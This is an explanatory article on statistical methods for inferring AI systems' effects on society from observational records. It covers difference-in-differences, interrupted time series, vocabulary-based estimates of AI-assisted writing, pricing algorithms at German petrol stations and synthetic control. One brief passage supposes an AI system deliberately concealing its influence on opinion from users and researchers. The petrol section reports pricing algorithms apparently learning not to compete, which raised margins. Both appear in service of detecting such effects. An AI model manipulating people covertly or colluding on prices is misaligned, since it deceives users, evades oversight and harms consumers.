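# Inferring an AI system's causal influence on society from observational records

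## What does it mean to say that an AI system changed a social outcome?

Causal inference is the branch of statistics used to estimate what difference an action, policy or technology made. In an experiment, researchers decide who receives the thing under study. In observational causal inference, they don't have that control and must work from records of what happened.

Most questions about AI's effect on society have to be studied with observational methods, because developers tend to release AI systems to everyone at about the same time. When OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, nobody withheld it from a random set of towns or workers to measure the difference later. Anyone who wants to know whether chatbots have changed employment, language, opinion or how institutions run has to start from records such as payroll data, text archives and polls.

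To claim that ChatGPT reduced the hiring of junior programmers is to compare actual hiring with the hiring that would have happened without ChatGPT. Only the first is on record, and the methods in this field all estimate the second.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write the comparison in terms of potential outcomes, a framework that *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) traces to work on randomized experiments in the 1920s. The treatment here is exposure to an AI system, and the unit can be anything the system might affect, such as a person, a firm, or a country. Y(1) is the unit's outcome if the system reaches it, and Y(0) is the same unit's outcome at the same moment if the system does not. The causal effect is Y(1) − Y(0).

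Suppose a programmer spends five months looking for a job, and would have spent three had AI coding tools never appeared. The tools' effect on that programmer is two extra months of searching. We can't observe the three-month search, because the programmer lived through only one of the two histories. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The outcome that would have occurred had the AI system been absent or different is called the counterfactual.

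The counterfactual is not the same as the past. *From Controlled to Undisciplined Data* (Dominici, Bargagli-Stoffi and Mealli, 2020) gives the example of a woman who adopts a dog and has her depression measured a year later. Comparing her symptoms before and after the year does not give the dog's effect, because they might have changed anyway. Hiring also changes from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI.

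Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the unit would have stayed as it was. If someone flicks a switch and the light comes on, we can credit the switch without a comparison room, because lights that behave normally do not come on by themselves. Societies are rarely that stable. The other way is to estimate an average effect over many units instead of the effect on one. This uses the people, places or groups that the system reached (the treated units) to learn about Y(1), and others that stand in for their counterfactual (the comparison units) to learn about Y(0). The average can hide effects on individual units. For example, a chatbot that lengthens half of all job searches by two months and shortens the other half by two months has an average effect of zero.

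### Compared with what?

Holland wrote that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". An AI system's effect therefore has no definite size until someone specifies the alternative to compare it with, and a deployed system has at least three reasonable alternatives.

The most obvious alternative is no AI system. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Some could use any generative AI tool, and the rest had only traditional resources such as Wikipedia and the college library's website. On a test immediately afterwards, the students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later, the lead was 3.9 points. Both differences measure the effect of AI access relative to traditional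 resources. Contractor and Reyes note that some other studies compare AI with active alternatives, such as in-class active learning or human tutoring. Such a study could find no benefit from the same chatbot without contradicting these results.

"No system" is harder to define for a whole society. Without ChatGPT, people might well have used a rival's chatbot, so the effect of ChatGPT could differ greatly from the effect of chatbots in general.

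An older version of the system is a second possible baseline, and the natural one for judging an update. If a developer makes a chatbot more flattering, its users would otherwise have kept using the less flattering version. The update could do harm even if the chatbot does good overall.

The alternative can also be the same system answering differently. Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so a user who asks a question could have received a different reply. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) treats each such exchange as a small experiment and proposes that developers log at least one reply the user could have seen but did not, along with its probability relative to the reply the user got. An analyst could use these logs to estimate, for example, whether friendlier replies keep people talking for longer. The estimate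 would include the effects of whatever else tends to come with friendliness in the system's replies. This comparison is often the one that matters for influence on opinion, where the worry is more about which way chatbots' answers lean than about the existence of chatbots.

A study also has to define the treatment, because having access to a system is different from using it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a hospital experiment in which patients in the treatment group received free access to a chatbot before their consultation. They used it before 998 of 5,828 visits, or 17.1 percent. If the offer made no difference to patients who ignored it, the effect of using the chatbot was about six times the average effect of being offered it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer-service staff at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, gives separate estimates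 for access and for use. A study of a ban or a rollout usually estimates the effect of access first.

### Users and society

Writing just Y(1) and Y(0) for each person assumes that their outcome depends only on their own exposure. In principle, it can depend on everyone's. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that with N people, each either treated or not, every person has 2^N potential outcomes. With twenty people, that is more than a million potential outcomes per person.

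Suppose a chatbot improves cover letters, and applicants who use it get more interviews. If employers hold the same number of interviews as before, every interview a user gains is one that somebody else loses. The chatbot then helps its users without changing the total number of interviews. Economists use the term "spillovers" for such effects on people who are counted as untreated.

The effect on users is the difference that the system makes to the people who use it, with the rest of society as it is. The effect on society is the difference between a whole society with the system and the same society without it, so the unit is the society. *Choosing an analytic approach* (Stone, Schuler and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of comparison to evaluate American state laws. Each state has two potential outcomes in each year, one with the law and one without. Fifty states are few enough to cause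 statistical problems, and for a system that reaches the whole world at once there may be only one unit. Public argument about AI is mostly about the effect on society, but an experiment that gives some people access and withholds it from others estimates something closer to the effect on users.

### Why users and non-users are a poor comparison

The simplest way to fill in the missing Y(0) is to use the outcomes of people who do not use the system, but these people often differed from users to begin with.

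In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed about 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations between November 2023 and January 2024 and linked their answers to government registers. About 41 percent had used ChatGPT for work. Within the same occupation, users were younger and less experienced, and women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it. Users had also earned slightly more than their colleagues before ChatGPT arrived, which Humlum and Vestergaard attributed to more able workers being more likely to adopt it. Someone who attributed the whole pay gap between the two groups in 2024 to ChatGPT would therefore be counting a difference that existed before its release as one of its effects.

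Ability here is a confounder: it affects both exposure to the AI system and the outcome, so its influence can be mistaken for the system's. Firms that adopt AI also differ from those that don't. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that among American public companies, adopters of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organizations, had median revenue of about $2.3 billion, against $210 million for the rest. Some of the firms already had the product in 2024, when those revenues were measured, but firms' accumulated spending on research and on administration and sales, measured in 2021, also predicted adoption. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) similarly found that households' browsing habits before ChatGPT's release predicted which of them would take it up faster.

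Holland's algebra shows what goes wrong. In a slightly more general form than his:

observed difference = effect on users + (what users would have had anyway − what non-users had)

The term in brackets is the confounding. It can be positive or negative, so it can mask a real effect or make one appear where none exists.

An experiment removes the bracket by assigning exposure at random. Contractor and Reyes ran their sessions in pairs of computer labs and randomly chose which lab in each pair would allow AI. Any differences between the students in the two labs were therefore due to chance, and Dominici and colleagues stress that this holds for unmeasured characteristics as well as measured ones. Statistical adjustment without randomization can only compare people who are alike in their recorded characteristics. The Danish registers, for example, cover age, earnings, wealth and experience,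 but not curiosity.

### Difference-in-differences

If users and non-users differed from the start, one remedy is to compare how much each group changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change among treated units and subtracts the change among comparison units over the same period. The following example uses invented figures for average monthly pay, in Danish kroner.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
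|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 40,000 | 42,400 | +2,400 |
| Non-users | 38,000 | 39,900 | +1,900 |
| Gap | 2,000 | 2,500 | +500 |

Comparing the groups afterwards gives a difference of 2,500 kroner, of which 2,000 existed beforehand. Comparing users with their own past gives 2,400, which includes the 1,900 raise that non-users also got. Difference-in-differences subtracts that raise, giving 2,400 − 1,900 = 500. The method's counterfactual is the users' starting pay plus the non-users' raise, or 40,000 + 1,900 = 41,900, which is 500 less than users earned.

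All of this depends on parallel trends, the assumption that treated and comparison units would have changed equally without the AI system. This is a weaker assumption than random assignment, because the two groups may start from different levels, but it is still a strong one. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) warn in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, a guide for practitioners, that parallel trends need not hold where people choose whether to take up the treatment. It may not hold in this example, because the ChatGPT users in the Danish survey were younger, and young workers' pay usually rises faster. The table would look the same however much users' pay would have risen without ChatGPT. If it would have risen by 2,300 kroner a month, the true effect is a gain of 100 kroner. If it would have risen by 2,600, ChatGPT lowered their pay by 200 kroner a month.

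Researchers commonly check whether outcomes in the two groups moved together before the system arrived. This is sensible, but Stone and colleagues explain that it cannot prove the assumption, which is about what the treated group would have done afterwards without the system, something nobody observes.

The estimate also depends on whether the analyst compares growth in kroner or in percent. Non-users' pay rose by 5 percent. If users' pay would also have risen by 5 percent without the system, it would have reached 42,000 kroner, and the estimated effect would fall from 500 kroner to 400. When the groups start from different levels, growth that is parallel in kroner is not parallel in percent, so the analyst must justify the choice. The analyst must also assume that the system had no effect before its official start. This assumption fails if, for instance, firms freeze hiring when they hear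 that a new model is coming.

Researchers must also choose whom to average over. As a teaching example, Baker and colleagues compare death rates in American counties whose states did or did not expand Medicaid, the public health insurance program, in 2014. Counting every county equally, they get 0.1 more deaths per 100,000 adults, a figure for the average county. Weighting counties by population gives 2.6 fewer, a figure for the average adult. Researchers studying AI across countries or firms of very different sizes face the same choice.

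### What an outside observer can see

People outside the AI companies usually have outcome series, such as employment counts, job postings, published text and opinion polls, many of which are public and go back well before the first chatbots. They also know when the major products came out, but a release date only marks when exposure became possible. The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, according to Chatterji and colleagues, and about half of that growth came from organizations that already had the product. A list of release dates would not show this growth. Surveys help fill the gap. They cover both users and non-users and can include questions about why people don't use the AI system, but they depend on memory and provide little information about what the system told anyone.

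The most useful records stay inside the companies. Chatterji and colleagues could analyze more than 17 million workplace messages because they worked for OpenAI, as staff or as paid contractors. But they could not tell whether a "non-adopter" was using a competitor's model, which would make adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they are. Athey and colleagues note that developers keep many old language models available for a time, but not all of them. An outsider often cannot reconstruct what a chatbot would have answered on a given day two years ago. Large technology firms also run thousands of randomized experiments a year, but academic researchers rarely get the data.

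So an outsider can often see that an outcome changed, and roughly when AI use was growing, without knowing who was exposed to what.

### Subtle influence

That is a serious handicap when the influence is subtle, which can mean several things.

- **Small per person.** If a chatbot changes the mind of one user in a hundred on some question, hardly anyone will notice, yet among 100 million users that makes a million changed minds. Whether a study would pick it up depends on its statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists.
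- **Gradual.** An effect that builds up over years has no sharp before and after, and it is easy to mistake for a trend that was already under way.
- **Spread over many outcomes.** A system might slightly shift what people buy, which words they use and whom they trust. A researcher who studies one of these at a time could find nothing much in any of them.
- **Deliberately inconspicuous.** The system, or whoever controls it, might favor the kinds of influence that are hardest to see in the available records, for example by pushing a view only on users who seem unlikely to object or to tell anyone.

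Influence can be small, gradual or diffuse without anyone intending it to be. Deliberately concealed influence is harder to detect, because whoever is hiding it can adapt to the way researchers look for it.

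## Can a break in a single record reveal an AI system's effect?

When an AI system reaches everyone at once, there is no unexposed group to compare with, and an outsider may have only the system's release date and one record of an outcome. The usual method is then interrupted time series analysis, which uses the record from before the release to estimate what would have happened without the system.

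### Projecting the earlier trend

The analyst fits a line to the outcome before the release, extends it past the release date, and takes the gap between the line and the observed values as the effect. Suppose an index of job postings has been rising by 1 point a month and stands at 100 when a chatbot is released. If that trend continued, the index would reach 112 a year later. If it reaches only 106, the estimated effect is 106 − 112 = −6, even though postings rose.

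Analysts usually fit the periods before and after together, in what statisticians call a segmented regression. In the simplest version that Stone and colleagues give, adapted here to a release date:

outcome = β0 + β1 × time + β2 × after + β3 × time since release + error

"After" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on, and "time since release" stays at 0 until the release. The coefficients have these meanings:

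- β0 is the level at the start of the record.
- β1 is the trend before the release, here 1 point a month.
- β2 is the immediate jump at the release.
- β3 is the change in the trend afterwards.

The estimated effect after 12 months is β2 + 12 × β3. An effect of −6 could come from an immediate drop of 6 points with no change in trend, or from no immediate drop and a trend that is lower by half a point a month. After two years, the effect would still be −6 in the first case but −12 in the second.

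The gap is the system's effect only if the outcome would have kept its level and trend without the system. Nobody can check this assumption, and it becomes less plausible the further ahead the analyst projects.

Koonchanok (2026), in *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?*, used the method to look for an effect of ChatGPT on a Reddit forum for students preparing for the SAT, an American college admission test, with data from August 2021 to July 2024. Requests to explain particular questions, which a chatbot can often answer, showed no statistically significant jump at the launch or change in trend. Requests for advice on strategy did not jump either, but their monthly growth rate rose by about 4.5 percentage points. By the end of the period, this increase had compounded to more than twice the projected number of requests.

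The estimates are less decisive than Koonchanok's conclusion that generative AI had not displaced help from other students. The estimate for explanation requests is compatible with anything from an immediate fall of about 19 percent to a rise of about 7 percent, and requests about math fell by about 14 percent at the launch before partly recovering. The projection also extends 20 months past the launch, longer than the 16 months of data before it. Only four calendar months occur twice in that earlier period, so the model had to estimate most of the school year's seasonal pattern from months when ChatGPT was already available.

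### Forecasting from related series

A straight line is a crude forecast. If the whole economy slows in the month a chatbot comes out, the line will overshoot, and the analyst will blame the chatbot for the shortfall. Bayesian structural time series models try to avoid this by using related series to predict the outcome. A simple one looks like this:

outcome = baseline + b × related series + noise

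The baseline can drift a little each month, and analysts often add a seasonal pattern. They fit the model only to data from before the release. Then they use the related series' actual values from after the release to predict the outcome.

In the job postings example, suppose postings for roofers usually move one for one with the index, and that a year after the release they are 4 points below their own earlier trend. The model would then predict 108 for the index instead of 112, and the estimated effect would shrink from −6 to −2. This adjustment works only if the chatbot did not affect the related series. If it reduced postings for roofers too, the estimate would leave out part of the chatbot's effect. Series that are closely related to an outcome but unaffected by a general-purpose chatbot can be hard to find.

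The model is called Bayesian because the analyst starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and narrows the ranges using the data from before the release. The analyst then simulates thousands of paths that the outcome could have taken without the system. The paths spread out over time because the drift accumulates. If the baseline typically drifts by 1 point a month, it typically drifts by √12, or about 3.5 points, in a year. The 95 percent range then reaches almost 7 points on either side of the forecast, so a gap of 6 points could be drift alone.

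### Why 48 months can be worth 12

Neighboring months in a social record tend to resemble each other even after the analyst removes the trend. Unusually strong hiring in one month often continues into the next because its cause is still present. Statisticians call this resemblance autocorrelation, and it means that each new month partly repeats the information in the month before.

If the correlation between neighboring months is ρ and fades steadily with distance, a standard approximation is that n months provide roughly as much information about an average as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent months. With 48 months and a correlation of 0.6, that is 48 × 0.4/1.6 = 12 independent months. An analyst who treats the 48 months as independent will report a margin of error half as wide as it should be, and will too often report a break when the series has only drifted by chance. Switching to weekly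 data helps little, because neighboring weeks are usually even more alike. The analyst has to build the correlation into the model or widen the margin of error to allow for it.

### Gradual adoption and coincidences

An AI system could cause a sudden jump in a social record only if many people started using it at once. Adoption usually takes months or years, so the effect is more likely to be a bend, with β2 near zero and a change in β3. Koonchanok's model included a gradually increasing term for this reason.

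A bend takes longer to detect than a jump. If the chatbot lowers the growth of job postings by half a point a month, the gap after three months is only 1.5 points, which ordinary variation can easily hide. The analyst can wait for the gap to grow, but the longer the wait, the less reliable the projection becomes and the more unrelated events can affect the outcome.

An event in the same month as the release causes a worse problem. In the regression, the event's "after" variable would contain the same zeros and ones as the chatbot's. The data can determine the sum of the two effects but not the size of each, even with another ten years of data. Economists who disagree about whether ChatGPT's launch reduced the hiring of young workers face a version of this problem.

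Later events can also distort the estimated change in trend. During the period Koonchanok studied, the SAT changed from a paper test to a digital one, in March 2023 for students abroad and March 2024 for those in the United States. Students facing a new format have good reason to ask for advice on strategy, even if chatbots did not exist. The model had no separate term for the new test, so any such requests would count toward the apparent effect of ChatGPT.

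### Measuring AI-assisted writing by its vocabulary

A break is less likely to be a coincidence when an AI system leaves a distinctive mark. Chatbots overuse certain words, and *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) used this to estimate how many scientists write with chatbots. The researchers took 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of 2024 abstracts that would contain it.

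"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted. "Potential", a much more common word, appeared in an extra 5.2 percent of all abstracts, which suggests that chatbots had processed at least that many. To raise this lower bound, Kobak and colleagues counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. The excess was 13.4 percent for a list of ten common words and 13.6 percent for a separate list of 291 rarer words, which they averaged to get 13.5 percent.

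The same analysis was run as a placebo test on earlier years, when no effect was possible, to see how large an estimate chance produces. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its predicted share by more than 1 percentage point. The Covid pandemic did produce large excesses, but almost entirely in words about the subject matter, such as "respiratory". The excess words of 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives that fit any topic. It is hard to think of another event that would have made researchers in unrelated fields start using words like "delving" and "showcasing" at about the same time.

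The true share is probably much higher than 13.5 percent. A chatbot may edit an abstract without adding any of the listed words, or the abstract may have contained one of them already. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tried to correct for both. Let s be the share of papers written with AI help, h the share of unaided papers that contain a given word, and a the same share among AI-assisted papers. The share of all papers that contain the word is then

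q = (1 − s)h + sa

Nobody knows a, but it cannot be more than 1, so s must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). The word "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33 percent predicted from the 2018 to 2022 trend. The gap is 17 percentage points, so s is at least 0.17/0.67, or 25 percent. With a long enough list of words, nearly every AI-assisted paper will contain at least one, so a is close to 1 and the lower bound becomes an estimate. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that AI helped write 52 percent of full papers in 2024 and 89 percent in December 2025.

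These estimates are sensitive to the projection. One of their word lists matched 83 percent of papers in 2022 and 95 percent in 2025. If about 84 percent would have matched in 2025 without AI, the formula implies that AI helped write 0.11/0.16, or about 69 percent, of the papers, close to their published figure of 68 percent. But if researchers had started using words common in chatbot output even when writing unaided, so that 90 percent of human-written papers would match, the same data would imply that AI helped write only half of the papers.

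Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that the projection becomes less reliable the further it extends past 2022. Some people may be copying chatbots' vocabulary, as one study of spoken words suggests, while others avoid words that now look artificial. A simulation recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points, but it took human word use as known, so it tested the formula and not the projection. Surveys offer some independent support. In one by the publisher Wiley, more than 70 percent of respondents in mid-2025 said they used AI for help with writing.

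The copying distorts an estimate of how many papers AI helped write, but anyone studying AI's influence on language would want to include it.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, looked for AI-assisted text outside science. They estimated what mixture of human and AI writing would best match the text in each collection, rather than projecting old trends forward.

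| Type of text | Estimated AI share in 2023 | Estimated AI share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | 15.3% (August) | 17.7% (August) |
| Corporate press releases on Newswire | 24.3% (December) | 23.8% (September) |
| United Nations press releases | 10.1% (third quarter) | 13.7% (third quarter) |
| LinkedIn job postings by small firms | 6–10% (July) | no data |

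The method estimated an AI share of 1.5 percent for complaints written before ChatGPT existed, which is roughly its false positive rate. The AI share began to surge three or four months after ChatGPT's launch and leveled off by late 2023. Liang and colleagues point out that this leveling off could mean that most people who wanted to use chatbots were already doing so, or that newer models' writing had become harder to recognize.

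All these studies measure the presence of AI-assisted text, not its consequences. Chatbots could write a quarter of all press releases without changing what anyone believes about the companies. Liang and colleagues did not measure whether consumers who used AI got better results from their complaints. The word counts do provide a rough record of exposure, which outsiders often lack. To find a consequence, a researcher has to connect that exposure to some other outcome.

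### Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) made that connection for petrol-pricing software in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. According to trade publications, AI-based pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. No public record showed which stations had adopted it, but German law requires stations to report every price change immediately. This gave the researchers detailed prices for every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018.

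They identified adopters with structural break tests, which search a record for the date when its pattern changed. For each station and each week, the test compares one description of the whole period with separate descriptions of the time before and after that week. The F-statistic measures how much better the separate descriptions fit, and the week with the highest value is the best candidate for a break. A search over many weeks will often find a fairly high value by chance, so the test needs a stricter threshold than a test of one date chosen in advance.

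A station might also change its pricing for reasons unrelated to software, such as a new manager. The researchers therefore looked at how often each station changed its prices, by how much, and how fast it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures had their best-candidate breaks within four weeks of each other. About 30 percent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017, when the software was spreading. Clark and Ershov (2023) summarize a later version, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, which used four measures. It dropped the size of price changes and added responses to crude oil prices and to local weather, and about 20 percent of stations qualified. Either rule will mislabel some stations, because unrelated breaks sometimes fall close together.

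Comparing adopters' profit margins with other stations' could still be confounded, because better-run stations might be more likely to buy the software. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects a station's margins only by affecting whether it adopts. Their instrument was the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, which they took as a sign that the brand's headquarters was helping its stations pay for the software or learn to use it.

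Suppose that 60 percent of one brand's stations adopt and 20 percent of another's do, and that average margins rise by 0.4 cents a liter more at the first brand. If the two brands' margins would otherwise have moved in parallel, the 40-point difference in adoption caused the extra 0.4-cent rise, which implies an effect of 1 cent a liter per adopting station. The estimate does not depend on which managers within each brand chose to adopt.

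In the 2021 draft, adoption raised margins by 0.8 cents a liter, or about 9 percent. The effect depended heavily on local competition:

- Stations with no competitor in their postal code saw no statistically significant change.
- In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted.
- If both adopted, margins rose by 3.2 cents a liter, or about 38 percent, compared with markets where neither did.

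This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had raised margins only by forecasting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The researchers also found that where both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to respond immediately to the other's price cut with its own, which makes undercutting less profitable. Margins in these markets started to rise only about a year after both had adopted it. Assad and colleagues interpreted the delay as the algorithms gradually learning not to compete. An interrupted time series analysis that looked for a jump at the date of adoption would have missed the effect.

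The instrument is the weak point because headquarters can influence margins in other ways. Shell, for example, introduced a price-matching policy in 2015. If brands that promoted the software also changed how they competed, the estimates would include the effect of that change. But that change would also have to account for why margins rose in two-station markets only when both stations adopted the software. Using local broadband quality as the instrument instead gave similar though somewhat larger effects.

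The size of the margin increase is less certain than the pattern. Clark and Ershov estimated it at roughly 15 percent on average, and almost 40 percent in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted algorithmic pricing. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gave 30 percent for those markets when it announced a talk by Ershov. In the final version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) again found that margins rose only for stations with competitors, and in markets of two or three stations only if all of them adopted.

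The price records could not show whether competing stations had bought the same software. If they had, the supplier could have coordinated their prices, whereas different programs would have had to learn to avoid competing. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software in use, because the two cases call for different policies.

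## How can a comparison be built when only one place or group is affected?

If a single country bans a chatbot, other countries can help show what would have happened there without the ban, but any one of them may not resemble it closely enough. In such cases, the synthetic control method combines several countries into a weighted average that tracked the banning country before the ban, and uses that average as the counterfactual afterwards.

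### Weighting the comparison units

Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003) introduced the idea in *The Economic Costs of Conflict*, which estimates how much terrorism by the separatist group ETA cost the Basque Country. They compared the region with a "synthetic" Basque Country that was 85 percent Catalonia and 15 percent Madrid. Projecting the region's earlier growth would not have worked, because all of Spain was in a downturn when the attacks peaked. In the 1960s, output per person averaged $5,285 in the Basque Country, $5,271 in the synthetic one and $3,633 in Spain as a whole, so the synthetic region was a much closer match than the country. In the 1980s and 1990s, the real Basque Country was about 10 percent poorer than the synthetic one.

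Suppose an index of job postings stands at 16 in a country that is about to get a chatbot, and at 10 and 20 in two countries that are not getting one. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 reproduce the first country's figure, since 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16. A year later, the index has reached 12 and 22 in the two comparison countries. The same weights now give 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 22 = 18, which is the counterfactual. If the index in the country with the chatbot is actually 19, the estimated effect is 1.

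With more countries and a longer record, a computer looks for the weights that minimize

sum over earlier periods of (treated outcome − weighted average of comparison outcomes)²

Analysts often also match other characteristics that help predict the outcome, such as education levels. None of this requires data from after the event, so they can choose the comparison before they know what result it will give.

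The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, which keeps the counterfactual within the range of the comparison units. If two comparison countries started at 10 and 20 and the treated country started at 25, no such weights could match it. Weights of −0.5 and 1.5 would, but the analyst would have to assume that a pattern seen between 10 and 20 continues up to 25. In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) advise against using the method when the fit before the event is poor.

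They also explain why a good fit is worth having. Suppose each unit's outcome without the treatment is

outcome = shared trend + (sensitivity × shifting influence) + noise

Regions may differ in how sensitive they are to an influence that changes over time, such as the fortunes of the software industry. Difference-in-differences requires that influence to stay constant, so that it cancels out when the analyst subtracts the earlier outcome from the later one. Synthetic control lets it vary, provided that the weighted average of comparison regions is as sensitive to it as the treated region. Nobody can observe this sensitivity directly, but an average that followed the treated region through many ups and downs before the treatment probably shares it. A match over a few periods is weaker evidence, because with many regions to choose from, a computer can find an average that matches by chance.

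Abadie and colleagues had 19 years of earlier data for their own example, a tobacco control program that California adopted in 1988. They dropped states that introduced similar programs or large tax increases, which left 38 for the comparison. The best match was a mixture of Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut. By 2000, annual cigarette sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in this mixture.

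The comparison units must also be unaffected by the treatment. California's campaign may have turned people in other states against smoking, which would make the campaign's effect look smaller than it was. Such spillovers are hard to avoid with chatbots, since people can often get around national restrictions and text written by a chatbot can be shared anywhere.

### How unusual is the gap?

Some gap will usually appear after the event even if the treatment had no effect. The analyst therefore runs placebo tests, pretending each comparison unit in turn was the treated one and building a synthetic control for it from the others.

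A large gap means little for a unit that the method never fitted well. New Hampshire, for instance, had the highest cigarette sales of all the states in the comparison, so no average of the others could reproduce them. Abadie and colleagues therefore divided the average squared gap after 1988 by the average squared gap before. The ratio for California was about 130, higher than for any of the 38 other states. If r placebo units out of n have a ratio at least as high as the treated unit's, the p-value is

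p = (r + 1)/(n + 1)

For California this is 1/39, or 0.026. That is the probability that a state chosen at random to adopt the program would have had the highest ratio if the program had no effect.

With n comparison units, the p-value can never be lower than 1/(n + 1), however large the effect. The minimum is 1/20 with 19 units, which just meets the conventional 5 percent threshold, and 1/10 with nine, which is too high to meet it. *Basic Synthetic Control*, an online tutorial, applies the test to the Basque Country. After it drops the regions with a poor fit, the Basque gap ranks second out of eight. That gives a p-value of about 0.25, so on this test alone the 10 percent loss could be due to chance.

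A low p-value doesn't rule out a coincidence, such as a recession that hits only the treated country in the month a chatbot launches there.

### Augmented synthetic control

Often no weighted average of the unaffected places or groups closely matches the affected one. Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2018), in *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method*, keep the ordinary weights but use a second model to estimate the bias from the poor fit.

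The treated country starts at 25, so the closest the ordinary method can get is to put all the weight on the country that starts at 20 and later reaches 22. The index rose by 2 in both comparison countries, so a simple model would predict 27 for a country that starts at 25 and 22 for one that starts at 20. By that model, the ordinary counterfactual of 22 is 5 too low, and the correction raises it to 27. Weights of −0.5 and 1.5 on the two comparison countries would have given the same answer (−0.5 × 12 + 1.5 × 22 = 27), so the correction in effect allows negative weights. Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend ridge regression for the second model, which penalizes large coefficients and so limits how far the estimate extrapolates beyond the range of the data.

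Their significance test compares the gaps after the event with the gaps before it. Stewart, Hettinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Samples and Short Panels* that the p-value from this test also has a lower limit, which is 1/T for T periods in total.

### Synthetic difference-in-differences

Another remedy is to allow a permanent gap between the treated unit and its comparison, as difference-in-differences does. Doudchenko and Imbens (2016) do this in *Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods*, and *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (2018), by Arkhangelsky and colleagues, builds on it. The weighted average then only has to run parallel to the treated unit before the event, rather than match its level.

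The method also weights the earlier periods. Those in which the comparison units looked most as they did after the event count for more, so an unusual stretch such as the first months of the pandemic may count for little. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024), which used the method as a second way to estimate the effect of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, describes periods close to the treatment as getting more weight than distant ones. The estimate is

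effect = (treated after − weighted treated before) − (weighted comparison after − weighted comparison before)

If the treated country went from 30 to 33 while the weighted average went from 16 to 18, the effect is 3 − 2 = 1. Ordinary synthetic control could not have matched a country at 30. The analyst must still assume that the two would have stayed parallel without the treatment, but only for a comparison chosen because it ran parallel before.

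The choice of method can greatly change the estimate. *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences (SDID) in Stata*, another tutorial, applies three of the methods to the California data. Difference-in-differences gives a fall of 27 packs per person per year, synthetic control 19, and synthetic difference-in-differences 16. The first figure is probably too large, because cigarette sales were already falling faster in California than elsewhere before the program, and plain difference-in-differences counts that faster decline as an effect of the program. The newer methods also have weaknesses, including some bias in the small samples that Stewart and colleagues simulated.

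### Have people started talking like ChatGPT?

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined speech to see whether people had adopted chatbots' vocabulary as their own, which word counts in scientific abstracts could not show. They had no unexposed group of English speakers for comparison, so they compared words instead. ChatGPT strongly favors some words and neither favors nor avoids others. Trends in the neutral words can be used to estimate how use of the favored words would have changed without ChatGPT.

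To find the words that OpenAI's models favor, the researchers had the models edit texts written by people. They scored each word by how much the editing raised the odds that a text contained it. In scientific abstracts, "delve" scored highest, with odds more than 50 times as high after editing.

They then transcribed English-language podcasts from 2017 to April 2026 and kept 824,634 episodes that sounded unscripted. For each favored word, they tracked the share of episodes per month that contained it. The comparison pool was the 100 words whose use had followed the most similar path in the six years before ChatGPT. They excluded words that ChatGPT over- or underuses. They also excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to the favored word, because someone who starts saying "delve" may say "explore" less often. The synthetic "delve" consisted mainly of "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars".

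The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its synthetic control.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after launch | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (p = 0.010) | −15% (p = 0.25) |
| Education | +32% (p = 0.06) | −11% (p = 0.49) |
| Business | +31% (p = 0.04) | −30% (p = 0.07) |
| Sports | −7% (p = 0.66) | −38% (p = 0.21) |
| Sample of all categories | +9% (p = 0.22) | −35% (p = 0.05) |

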